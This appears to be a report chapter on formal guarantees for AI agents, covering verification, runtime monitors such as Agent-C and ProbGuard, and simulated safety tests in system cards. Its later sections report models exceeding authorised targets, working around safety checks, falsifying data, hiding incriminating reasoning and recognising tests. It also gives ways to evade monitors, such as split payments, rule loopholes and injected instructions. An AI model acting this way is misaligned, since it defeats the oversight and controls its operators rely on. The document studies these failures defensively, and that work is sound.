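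With a finite list of prompts, running the network on every one is enough to prove that the choices match. Robustness to internal changes needs a different argument, because there are infinitely many possible changes. Suppose the score of each candidate token is a weighted sum of the final internal values, and token $a$ leads token $b$ by $m$. No change smaller than

$$\frac{m}{\|w_a-w_b\|}$$

can put $b$ ahead, where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the two lists of weights and the double bars denote length. If the lead is 2 and the difference between the weights has length 4, the choice is safe against any change smaller than 0.5. The paper states that its result does not verify the unmodified GPT-2.

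Researchers have also tried methods that start from the generated text or from the architecture. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies probabilistic model checking, the technique behind PRISM, to generated text. The method must limit its search, because even three possible tokens at each of 20 steps give about 3.5 billion continuations of a single prompt. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) relates types of transformer to simpler abstract machines whose abilities are well understood. This can show what an architecture can compute, but not whether a particular trained model behaves safely.

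For whole agents, a "guarantee" often means a statistical bound. Bensalem and colleagues use the word this way and describe contracts that hold with probability at least $p$, at confidence $1-\delta$, over $k$ steps. Estimating such a probability requires only samples of the agent's behaviour, so the model can be any size. But as with simulated aircraft encounters, the bound applies only to the distribution the samples came from.

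| Subject | Property | Model size | Inputs covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers in the 2026 contest | the label stays the same | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | small changes to one image per case, with 123 of 200 cases proved | proof |
| *Towards Verifiable Transformers* | one circuit matches a short program | about the size of GPT-2, modified | 1,280 prompts | proof |
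| Sampled agent behaviour | a rule holds over a set number of steps | any | the sampled distribution | statistical bound |

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a way to obtain guarantees without analysing the whole network. One co-author is Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex. The proposal has three components:

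- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. It plays the role of M.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It plays the role of P.
- The verifier checks that an output satisfies the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof that others can check.

A powerful AI system would then act only through a "gatekeeper", which releases an output if the verifier can show it is safe. This resembles the aircraft monitor that accepts an advisory only if a backup would still work afterwards. The proposal also allows approval for a limited period. If the verifier cannot approve the next period in time, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode.

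The proposal doesn't require certainty that nothing will go wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2025 reply by co-author Nora Ammann, distinguishes several kinds of proof. A proof might show that two subsystems never run at the same time, or that the chance of a component exceeding 15°C is at most 1%. A weaker kind shows only that a calculation would reach a correct bound if it ran long enough, so its current figure may still be wrong.

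### The missing world model

Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem from showing that the AI system is safe to showing that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather developers analysed the threats directly.

Dickson illustrates the gap with the Perseverance spacecraft, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check that its software would not fail because of internal bugs, but they did not prove that the spacecraft would land safely. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, so eliminating software failures would still leave about 80% of the risk.

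The difficulty is greater for biology and human behaviour. Dickson notes that in 2022, a leading simulation of a single minimal cell, containing two billion atoms, covered only 20 minutes of its life. Predicting exactly how a new virus affects a person would mean simulating years of activity in trillions of more complex cells. To prove that a chatbot's answer never misinforms anyone, a developer would have to model every person who might read it.

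Ammann replies that the world model has to be sound but not exact. For instance, it can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. It also doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions, because it can leave some quantities unspecified. The over-approximations in the aircraft proofs use the same idea.

In those proofs, separation became unprovable once the model let the intruder chase the ownship. An agent that emails a stranger presents a similar problem. If the world model allows the recipient to do anything, including using the message to hurt someone, then "no harm results" is unprovable. If the model excludes recipients who would do that, someone needs evidence that they don't exist.

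Ammann's reply works much better for a property such as "the agent emails only addresses on this list", which doesn't depend on what the recipients do. A comment on Dickson's post makes a similar point about machines that synthesise DNA. Proving that a machine cannot make certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating the human body, but the proof doesn't protect against a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed.

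Ammann also argues that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit. The racing-car experiments support her argument, because the proofs included explicit assumptions about the lidar, and the researchers could see which one had failed when the car crashed. She adds that a runtime monitor can compare the world model with what happens and switch to a backup if they differ. But that helps only if the backup can still prevent the harm, and an agent often cannot recall an email it has sent.

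Even a correct proof may be about a different system from the one in use. Dickson points out that someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether a proof applies to the system that is answering. In the comments below *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defender of the approach conceded in early 2025 that it had no compelling demonstrations yet.

### What happened to Safeguarded AI

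The main attempt to put the proposal into practice was Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple directed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

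In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced the end of an £18 million strand to develop the machine-learning capabilities the gatekeeper needed. Dalrymple expected general-purpose models to acquire many of those capabilities soon anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. It later cancelled a second funding round for physical applications so it could concentrate on cybersecurity.

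According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the original plan relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, and events proved this wrong. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. These changes explain why the plan no longer suited the circumstances, but they don't show whether a gatekeeper for a general-purpose agent would have worked.

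Ammann took over as director in 2026, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast episode with an introduction written by an AI model, reports that he no longer thinks a general slowdown of AI development is viable. He now hopes that well-aligned AI systems will form a coalition and use the proof tools to prove things to each other.

As of early December 2026, ARIA is inviting teams to use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and the programme is due to run until the end of 2027. The aim has largely changed from proving that an AI agent's actions are safe to having agents prove that software is correct. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task.

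### When proofs become cheap

Finding proofs has become much easier since the aviation work. The New York Times (2026) reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* that in October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released an AI-found refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that it came with a proof checked in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The AI company Anthropic (2026) reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that one of its models found the main algorithm for a separate refutation without human input.

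The new result doesn't make network verification fast, even though the NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues uses 3-SAT. The result removes one reason to think the hardest cases need exponential time, but it doesn't provide a polynomial-time algorithm. Translating a network's arithmetic into 3-SAT would also create far more variables than the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network, which could cancel any gain.

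The refutation is more relevant as an example of what AI can now prove. But its specification was unusually easy to write, because mathematicians agree on the definitions of 3-SAT and running time, and the theorem needs no model of the physical world. A claim that an agent does no harm needs such a model, and people don't agree on the definition of harm.

The ACAS Xu benchmark shows that faster proof helps little when the specification is the problem. Programs now settle every case of φ2 within the contest's time limit, but they cannot determine whether φ2 is a sensible requirement. Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proving but saw much less evidence that it would soon help with modelling and specification. In a 2026 thesis, Ammann similarly expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

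Proofs that take only seconds can help with that checking, because engineers can vary many assumptions, as Julian and Kochenderfer did with the pilot's accelerations, and find out which ones matter. AI systems can also search for surprising behaviour that a specification permits, and ARIA is funding tools that present such cases to people. Someone then has to recognise the behaviour as a mistake. Engineers also still have to measure facts about the world, such as how often a real lidar misses a shiny wall.

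### Verified software written by agents

Making proofs easier to produce helps most when an agent writes a program together with a proof that the program is correct. A small checker examines the proof, so nobody has to trust the agent or analyse its network. The world model is also more manageable, because it consists mainly of the programming language's rules and the computer's behaviour, which engineers have already documented in detail.

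Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, calls this approach "vericoding" and reports success rates of 82% in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. A low success rate is less worrying here than in most software development because the checker, if it works, rejects failed proofs. A failure wastes time but doesn't let an incorrect program through.

The specification can still be wrong. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that

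$$\text{output}_1 \le \text{output}_2 \le \dots \le \text{output}_n.$$

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this condition. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. An agent under pressure to produce a proof might exploit such an omission, and the checker would accept the result.

Lean also allows a proof to depend on unproved assumptions that its author added, so anyone relying on the proof has to check those assumptions as well. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) accepts a certificate only if it passes both Lean's check and a separate audit.

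In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attack by testers. The systems tested included a crewed helicopter. According to Ammann's thesis, the effort of writing such proofs has grown quickly with the size of the software, and AI could reduce that effort. ARIA's new projects work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each verified system, which can expose false assumptions in the proof.

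Companies are pursuing the same idea. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* reports on a company that Barrett co-founded in 2026. *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) describes a smaller start-up in London whose AI tool searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules.

Some tasks are hard to specify as a program. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who can write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that reproduces how they recognise their mother. Collision avoidance is closer to steering the rocket, since people can write explicit rules for it and prove them safe. Finding a centreline in a camera image, as TaxiNet does, is closer to recognising a face. Tegmark conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, people will be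 able to turn a larger share of what the networks have learned into verified code. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to remain better at some tasks, so the risks in those tasks will need another solution.

He also doubts that people will use AI only to write tools. A tool becomes an agent if someone repeatedly asks it which action a robot should take next and sends each answer to the robot. A proof about the software an agent writes doesn't cover the agent's other actions. An agent that has written a verified firewall could still switch it off if it has permission.

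## Enforcing rules on an agent's actions

Developers can stop an agent from switching off a firewall without proving anything about the agent's language model. A separate program checks each tool call before it runs and blocks any call that breaks a formal rule. The aircraft monitor uses the same design but checks advisories instead of tool calls.

Dantas and colleagues call runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents. Three of the approaches in their survey use formal rules or models:

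- Temporal-logic monitors compare each call with the earlier ones, using rules about order such as "verify the customer's identity before showing an order".
- Workflow checks examine a whole plan before it runs. AgentProof, for example, treats the plan as a graph of steps and searches for paths that break a rule. It found that 55% of 18 workflows failed a requirement for human approval. It takes less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 steps, but it needs the complete graph in advance, and most agents choose their next step as they go.
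- Probabilistic monitors estimate how likely the agent is to break a rule later, and step in when the risk is too high.

### An invoice rule as a state machine

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices under the rule "no payment above $10,000 without recorded approval". The wording leaves open whether one approval can cover two payments. Assume that it can't, and that each approval names an invoice, a payee and an amount. For each such combination above the limit, the monitor keeps a copy of this state machine:

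| Current state | Next state if a manager approves | Next state if the agent pays |
|---|---|---|
| Not approved | Approved | Violation |
| Approved | Approved | Not approved |

If a payment would lead to "violation", the monitor blocks it and the state stays the same. Payments of up to $10,000 go through without a check. Here are two sequences of actions, each for an invoice of $14,000:

| Invoice | Action | State before | Monitor's decision | State after |
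|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | manager approves $14,000 | not approved | – | approved |
| 17 | agent pays $14,000 | approved | allow | not approved |
| 17 | agent pays $14,000 again after a network error | not approved | block | not approved |
| 18 | agent pays $14,000 | not approved | block | not approved |
| 18 | agent pays $7,000 | not approved | allow | not approved |
| 18 | agent pays another $7,000 | not approved | allow | not approved |

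The monitor guarantees that, for each combination of invoice, payee and amount above the limit, the agent never makes more payments than there are recorded approvals. The proof uses the invariant

$$\text{payments} + c \le \text{approvals},$$

where $c$ is 1 in the "approved" state and 0 otherwise. Everything is zero at the start. An approval adds one to the right side and at most one to the left. A payment can go through only in the "approved" state, and it adds one payment while $c$ falls from 1 to 0, so the left side doesn't change. A blocked call changes nothing.

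The language model doesn't appear in this proof, so the guarantee holds for any model, including an adversarial one. But the proof assumes that every payment passes through the monitor, that the payment tool pays exactly what the call specifies, and that only managers can write to the approval record. It also assumes that the monitor finishes with one payment before it checks the next, because otherwise two simultaneous calls could use the same approval.

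### What the invoice guarantee leaves out

The monitor checks that an approval exists but not how the agent obtained it. The agent might tell the manager that it had compared the invoice with the delivery when it hadn't. The record of the manager's approval would look the same as if the manager had been well informed.

The monitor also can't verify that the invoice is real, so a forged one goes through if a manager approves it. The company could require a matching purchase order and delivery note, but the guarantee would then depend on those records being accurate, just as an aircraft monitor's guarantee depends on its sensors.

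Small payments can defeat the purpose of the rule. The agent paid invoice 18 in full without approval, and it could move $990,000 the same way in 99 payments of $10,000. A better rule would require approval once the total paid to one payee within 30 days exceeds $10,000, which would have blocked the second $7,000 payment. Someone could still spread the money over several payees. A monthly cap on the agent's total spending is harder to evade, but once the agent reached it, the cap would also hold up legitimate small payments.

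### Agent-C and the order of tool calls

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, a monitor for more complex rules. Developers write the rules in a small language with terms such as "Before", "After" and "Forall". Agent-C records every tool call and its result. When the model proposes a call, a logic solver checks whether

$$\text{record so far} \;\wedge\; \text{proposed call} \;\wedge\; \text{rules}$$

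can all be true together for some continuation of the run. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. After a set number of failed attempts, it makes a harmless call that only records an error.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that Agent-C lets through. They assume that no other program changes the databases in the meantime.

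Agent-C was tested on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks in which the agent followed every rule, and the percentage in which it also completed the task correctly.

| Model | Setting | Followed the rules, no monitor | Completed within the rules, no monitor | Completed within the rules, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
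| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | shop | 93.0 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 70.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5 | shop | 91.9 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5 | airline | 71.3 | 38.0 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | shop | 37.7 | 25.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | airline | 35.3 | 17.3 | 35.8 |

With Agent-C, the agents followed the rules in every task. With AgentSpec, an earlier monitor whose rules can't refer to the contents of the shop's database, Qwen3-32B followed the rules in only 84% of the shop tasks.

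The last two columns leave out any task that an unmonitored agent finished by breaking a rule, so they don't show that Agent-C helps agents finish more tasks. The total number of finished tasks could have fallen. Agent-C also increased the average task time with Qwen3-32B from 333 seconds to 480.

The researchers added 17 shop tasks in which the customer tries to get the agent to break a rule, for example by sending a refund to a different account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful action in 29% of these tasks without a monitor and in none of them with Agent-C. Seventeen tasks are weak evidence on their own, but the proof supports the result wherever the rules forbid the harmful action.

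Some rules require the customer's consent, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool that records it. Because the agent itself calls this tool, Agent-C can guarantee that the call came before the refund but not that the customer agreed. An invoice monitor built this way would let the agent approve its own payments.

### ProbGuard and early warnings

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, give the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and fetching a parcel are each harmless, but together they can break the rule. ProbGuard therefore tries to predict violations. It describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, and uses recorded runs to estimate the probability of moving from situation $i$ to situation $j$:

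$$\hat P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k_i}.$$

Here $n_{ij}$ counts the recorded moves from $i$ to $j$, $n_i$ counts all moves from $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of situations that can follow $i$. The extra 1 keeps possible but unseen moves from getting a probability of zero. For example, if all eight recorded moves from $i$ went to one of two possible next situations, the other gets a probability of 1/10. ProbGuard then calculates the probability that the agent stays safe, and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold.

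Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested two responses on simulated household tasks. One stops the agent, and the other adds a warning to its prompt.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strict threshold prevented most unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. Warnings preserved 80.4% of the original completion rate, but they are only text, and the model can ignore them. (Dantas and colleagues mistakenly give 80.4% as the completion rate itself.) ProbGuard adds under 50 milliseconds per decision when it calculates the probabilities in advance.

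ProbGuard's early-warning figures come from a driving simulator whose software contains no language model. At a threshold that caused no false alarms, warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. Dantas and colleagues describe 15.84 seconds as meaningful time for a human supervisor to intervene. The longest warning at any threshold came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but at that setting ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe run.

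ProbGuard learned each model from 30 runs, but Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that a formal guarantee of the model's accuracy would need at least 185. The guarantee also assumes that the next situation depends only on the present one. This assumption can fail if the yes-or-no facts leave out something important.

### Translating written rules into logic

When language models translate text into formal rules, even their wrong translations usually look right. On the planning benchmark, 96.1% of one model's translations were grammatically valid, although at most 34.2% of translations on that benchmark had the correct meaning. For translations into temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues report that 44.4% to 86.1% were correct, depending on how the system resolved ambiguous wording.

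The invoice rule shows how easily such an error can happen. A natural version in Agent-C's language would be "Before a payment above $10,000, there must be an approval for the same invoice". But "Before" requires only an earlier approval, so one approval would permit any number of payments of that invoice. The state machine blocks the second payment, and the "Before" version would too if it also checked that the invoice was still unpaid.

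Kamath and colleagues' own refund rule has a similar gap. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. The formal rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer. Unless the refund tool makes these checks, an agent could send the money to a stranger's gift card and still comply with the rule.

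The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the shop's rules from the policy text. In tests with a small Qwen model, these rules gave the same scores as the handwritten ones. That is encouraging, but testing reveals a mistake in a rule only if a task triggers it.

### The cost of checking

Checking a state machine during a run takes little computation because the monitor looks up only one table entry per call, but checking every possible run in advance can take much more. For example, ten invoices with three states each have $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combined states, while a runtime monitor stores only the ten current ones. According to Dantas and colleagues, exhaustive advance checks have handled plans of 5 to 30 actions. The problem is harder with several agents, and if each has only partial information, no algorithm can answer every question about what they could achieve together.

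Blocking forbidden actions can also keep agents from completing their tasks. In a 2026 study by Sah and colleagues, summarised in a survey by Dantas and colleagues, a monitor blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions on τ-bench, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents often tried another forbidden route, such as inventing a customer's ID number. The survey doesn't give a completion rate for these agents without the monitor, so it's unclear how much of the failure the monitor caused. Agent-C did far better on the same benchmark, perhaps because it has the model generate a permitted call instead of only blocking the forbidden one, though the two studies also used different models.

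### The case for layered guarantees

In their May 2026 position paper, Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Their example is a robot that visits residents in a care home. A policy check can reject a plan to enter rooms during rest hours before the robot moves. Finding out that one room is closed for a medical procedure requires a check of the surroundings, and avoiding a person in the corridor requires a check while the robot is moving. They propose a separate layer for each check, with

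$$P(\text{safe}) = P(\text{policy}) \times P(\text{surroundings} \mid \text{policy}) \times P(\text{motion} \mid \text{policy, surroundings}).$$

Each factor is the probability that a layer works, given that the earlier layers worked. With the paper's illustrative values, the result is $0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96 = 0.857$, so about one task in seven would be unsafe in some way. The product can't exceed its smallest factor, so strong layers can't make up for a weak one.

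The formula is sound and doesn't assume that the layers fail independently. But its factors are hard to estimate, because each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones and a model update can change all the probabilities. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that no existing statistical method handles all of this.

Their numerical example also contains an error. One formula, which they present as a lower bound, gives 0.830, while their exact calculation gives 0.826. The supposed bound subtracts each layer's failure probability from 1 and adds back the overlap between each pair of layers. A run in which all three layers fail is subtracted three times and added back three times, so the formula counts it as safe. The result is an upper bound, which in a real safety case would overstate how safe the system is. The value of 0.857 is also inconsistent with the others. Using the failure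 rates and overlaps behind the 0.826 figure, the second factor should be

$$\frac{1-0.05-0.10+0.02}{0.95} \approx 0.916,$$

not 0.94.

The claim that every agent needs these three layers is also too broad. It depends on the policy check finishing before the agent observes anything, but an invoice agent has to open the invoice to learn the amount, and Agent-C's refund rule has to look up how the customer originally paid. The motion layer requires a physical body, which an invoice agent doesn't have. The more general point about timing still applies, because a supplier's bank details might change between the approval and the payment, and only a check at the time of payment would catch this.

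### When doing nothing is not safe

An aircraft monitor needs a backup maneuver that is proved to work, because the aircraft keep moving while the system decides. The invoice agent's backup is not to pay. Only a payment can break the rule, so blocking a payment never breaks it, and the agent can wait for hours while a manager decides. Waiting may still do harm that the rule doesn't cover, for instance if a hospital's supplier stops delivering medicine over an unpaid bill.

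For the household agent, stopping can break the rule. If the monitor stops the agent after eight minutes outside the kitchen, the stove stays on and the agent exceeds the ten-minute limit two minutes later. The backup action therefore has to be returning to the kitchen, and the monitor has to trigger it early enough for the agent to get there within the limit.

Suppose the agent walks away from the kitchen in a straight line at a constant speed, and the monitor checks once a minute. After four minutes, the agent can safely continue for another minute, because the round trip would take ten minutes. After five minutes, another minute would make the round trip twelve minutes, so the monitor must send the agent back immediately. As with aircraft, this calculation depends on a model of motion, including the assumption that nothing blocks the way back.

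Leaving a software task unfinished can also be dangerous. An agent that stops while moving customer records between databases might have deleted the old copies before saving the new ones. Agent-C can express a rule such as "After opening a file, close it", but it can't force the agent to close the file. If the agent ends its run early, Agent-C marks the run as an error, and the theorem about complete runs doesn't cover that run.

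Bensalem and colleagues' design includes a planned response that brings the system to a safe state, which they call a "minimal risk condition". For a slow robot, stopping may be enough. An agent with many tools would need a suitable response for each kind of unfinished task, and developers would have to show that each response works from every state in which the monitor might trigger it.

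## Simulated tests of agents and the safety claims built on them

A runtime monitor can enforce only the rules that someone has written down. For the rest of an agent's behaviour, developers rely mainly on simulated tests. They publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, and sometimes use those results in a safety case.

### How a simulated test works

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an agent would pay an invoice without permission. Testers invent a company with employees, emails and accounts. A second language model plays the manager and answers the agent's messages. Mock tools return plausible results without moving any money. A grader then decides from the transcript whether the agent misbehaved. The grader can be an ordinary program if the question is exact, such as whether the agent called the payment tool without approval. For a vaguer question,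 such as whether the agent overstepped its instructions, the grader is usually another language model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which the agent uses workplace software for email, messaging and sales. Each task contains traps, such as ambiguous instructions, but can be completed safely. Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 3.4% of tasks, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

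### Tracing claims to their evidence

OpenAI's main claim is that "GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". "Aligned" roughly means that a model acts as its developer and users intend. Part of the evidence is a replay of 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's own use of its coding tool, Codex. Researchers removed the last turn of each conversation and had both models write a new one, while another language model simulated the tools. An automated monitor then rated the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

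| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 or higher | 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) |
| Flags at level 1 or 2 | 13.62% | 19.46% |
| Reasoning mentions a possible test | 9.6% | 2.8% |

If the flags are independent, the drop in severe ones is unlikely to be due to chance, although the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. A bigger concern is that the grader judges misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the drop may therefore reflect misbehaviour that the grader no longer detects. This probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the workplace tests count outcomes and show a larger improvement.

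The evidence supports the claim as a comparison. OpenAI also limits the claim by describing the replay as a signal about use inside the company, not a direct measure of safety elsewhere.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI calls Astra "our most aligned model" and tells users they can delegate tasks to it with greater confidence. As part of its evidence, OpenAI reports that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new test, compared with 48% for Sol. The test uses the hardest hacking exercises from the ExploitGym benchmark and hides a second copy of the answer in a nearby service that the model is not supposed to attack. OpenAI developed the test after the "Hugging Face incident", in which earlier models misbehaved severely while attempting such exercises.

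OpenAI reports a different behaviour in 0.2% of Astra's runs on this test, which implies at least 400 runs. If the runs are independent, the 3/n rule puts the true rate of attacks in this test below about 0.75%. OpenAI states in the card that a rate of zero does not show that Astra would respect every limit in real settings, because the test covers only two planted services. Another test in the same card supports that caution. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as trying to get harmful code into open-source software. Other language models simulated all the tools, so no real system was at risk.

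A third claim comes from monitoring real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports that monitoring inside the company caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks, or starting helper agents with permission checks turned off, in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". A completion is a single output, and an agent can produce many in one task. If a task takes 100 completions and each incident falls in a different task, almost 1% of tasks could be affected.

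Anthropic adds that its monitoring did not find any overtly malicious actions. The monitoring may have missed some, since Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic also lowered its overall confidence, rating the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low".

Other claims name the measurement they are based on. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit". In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic classed a test of online influence campaigns as inconclusive, partly because the campaigns' targets were simulated.

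Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out a full safety case as eight numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support it:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experience with deliberately adversarial training suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the training of these particular models produced it.
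- It is unlikely given the tests of the models' alignment.

Four weak reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if no single problem would undermine them all. For example, if models behave well whenever they recognise a test, both the tests of the current models and the experience with earlier ones could mislead. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

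### Why a test result may not carry over to use

A model's first reply can be a poor guide to what it does later. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises a test in which the broadcaster NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, four of them gave lists of candidates to some of the voters NPR had invented. Every chatbot would therefore have passed a test of first replies alone. OpenAI's replay has a similar weakness because it tests only the final turn of conversations that other models conducted, so it can't show how Astra's own early mistakes would affect the rest of a task.

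The choice of scenario can greatly change a failure rate. Sol attacked the forbidden service in 55.4% of the ExploitGym runs at maximum reasoning effort, but received severe flags in 0.135% of the replayed coding tasks, a rate about 400 times lower. The two tests count different kinds of misbehaviour, and neither figure predicts how often Sol would misbehave for a customer with a different mix of tasks.

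Repeating a scenario many times gives a precise result for that scenario only. In two tests of Astra, small changes to the instructions had large effects. In one of these tests, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which the model sometimes falsified data.

| Test | Instructions | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks outside a hacking exercise | internet access not mentioned | 60 of 499 (12%) |
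| Attacks outside a hacking exercise | internet access more explicitly ruled out | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| Falsified data | ordinary | 17 of 10,000 (0.17%) |
| Falsified data | harm from inaccurate data explained | 0 of 20,000 |

Someone who saw only the last row could apply the 3/n rule and conclude that the failure rate is below 0.015%. With the ordinary instructions, the failure rate was 11 times that limit. The 20,000 runs in the last row all had the same explanation in the prompt, so they all avoided failure for the same reason.

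Statisticians have a standard correction for trials that come in groups. If $n$ trials consist of groups of $m$ runs of the same scenario, and the results within a group have correlation $\rho$, the trials carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 10,000 trials made up of 100 scenarios with 100 runs each, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces this to about 917.

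Users may also search for failures. The company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, down from 27.0% for Sol. If the attempts were independent and every scenario equally vulnerable, a single attempt would succeed about 0.6% of the time, so a one-attempt test would greatly understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

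NPR's reporters got around most of the chatbots' refusals by writing that the user was "in a hurry". According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI objected that the experiment deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That objection is fair if the question is how often voters receive lists of recommended candidates. But Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a policy institute, argued that a rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time", and a single exception refutes a claim that it does.

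The system under test may also differ from the one people use. In Astra's workplace tests, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant cases without OpenAI's standard policy on asking for confirmation, and in 7.4% with it. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and concluded that Fable 5 would be similarly aligned because the underlying model is the same. That inference is reasonable for the model's own tendencies, but different safeguards could change what users experience.

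A dispute about the October 2026 election-information test concerned this point. The Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good and found that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. For Claude, the share was one in three. Anthropic responded that the researchers had done part of the testing through an API, an interface for software developers, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had separately checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable. That is the right way to answer the objection, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many questions the check covered and how closely the answers agreed.

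### When a model recognises the test

A collision-avoidance network gives the same advisory for the same numbers, whether they come from a simulator or from real sensors. A language model receives text, which may contain clues that the situation is a test. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how safely it behaves in use.

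In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to identify which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored higher than that developer's older ones.

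The researchers also found that differences between the models that had written the real transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings. A model may therefore be responding partly to another model's writing style, which makes scores from different studies hard to compare.

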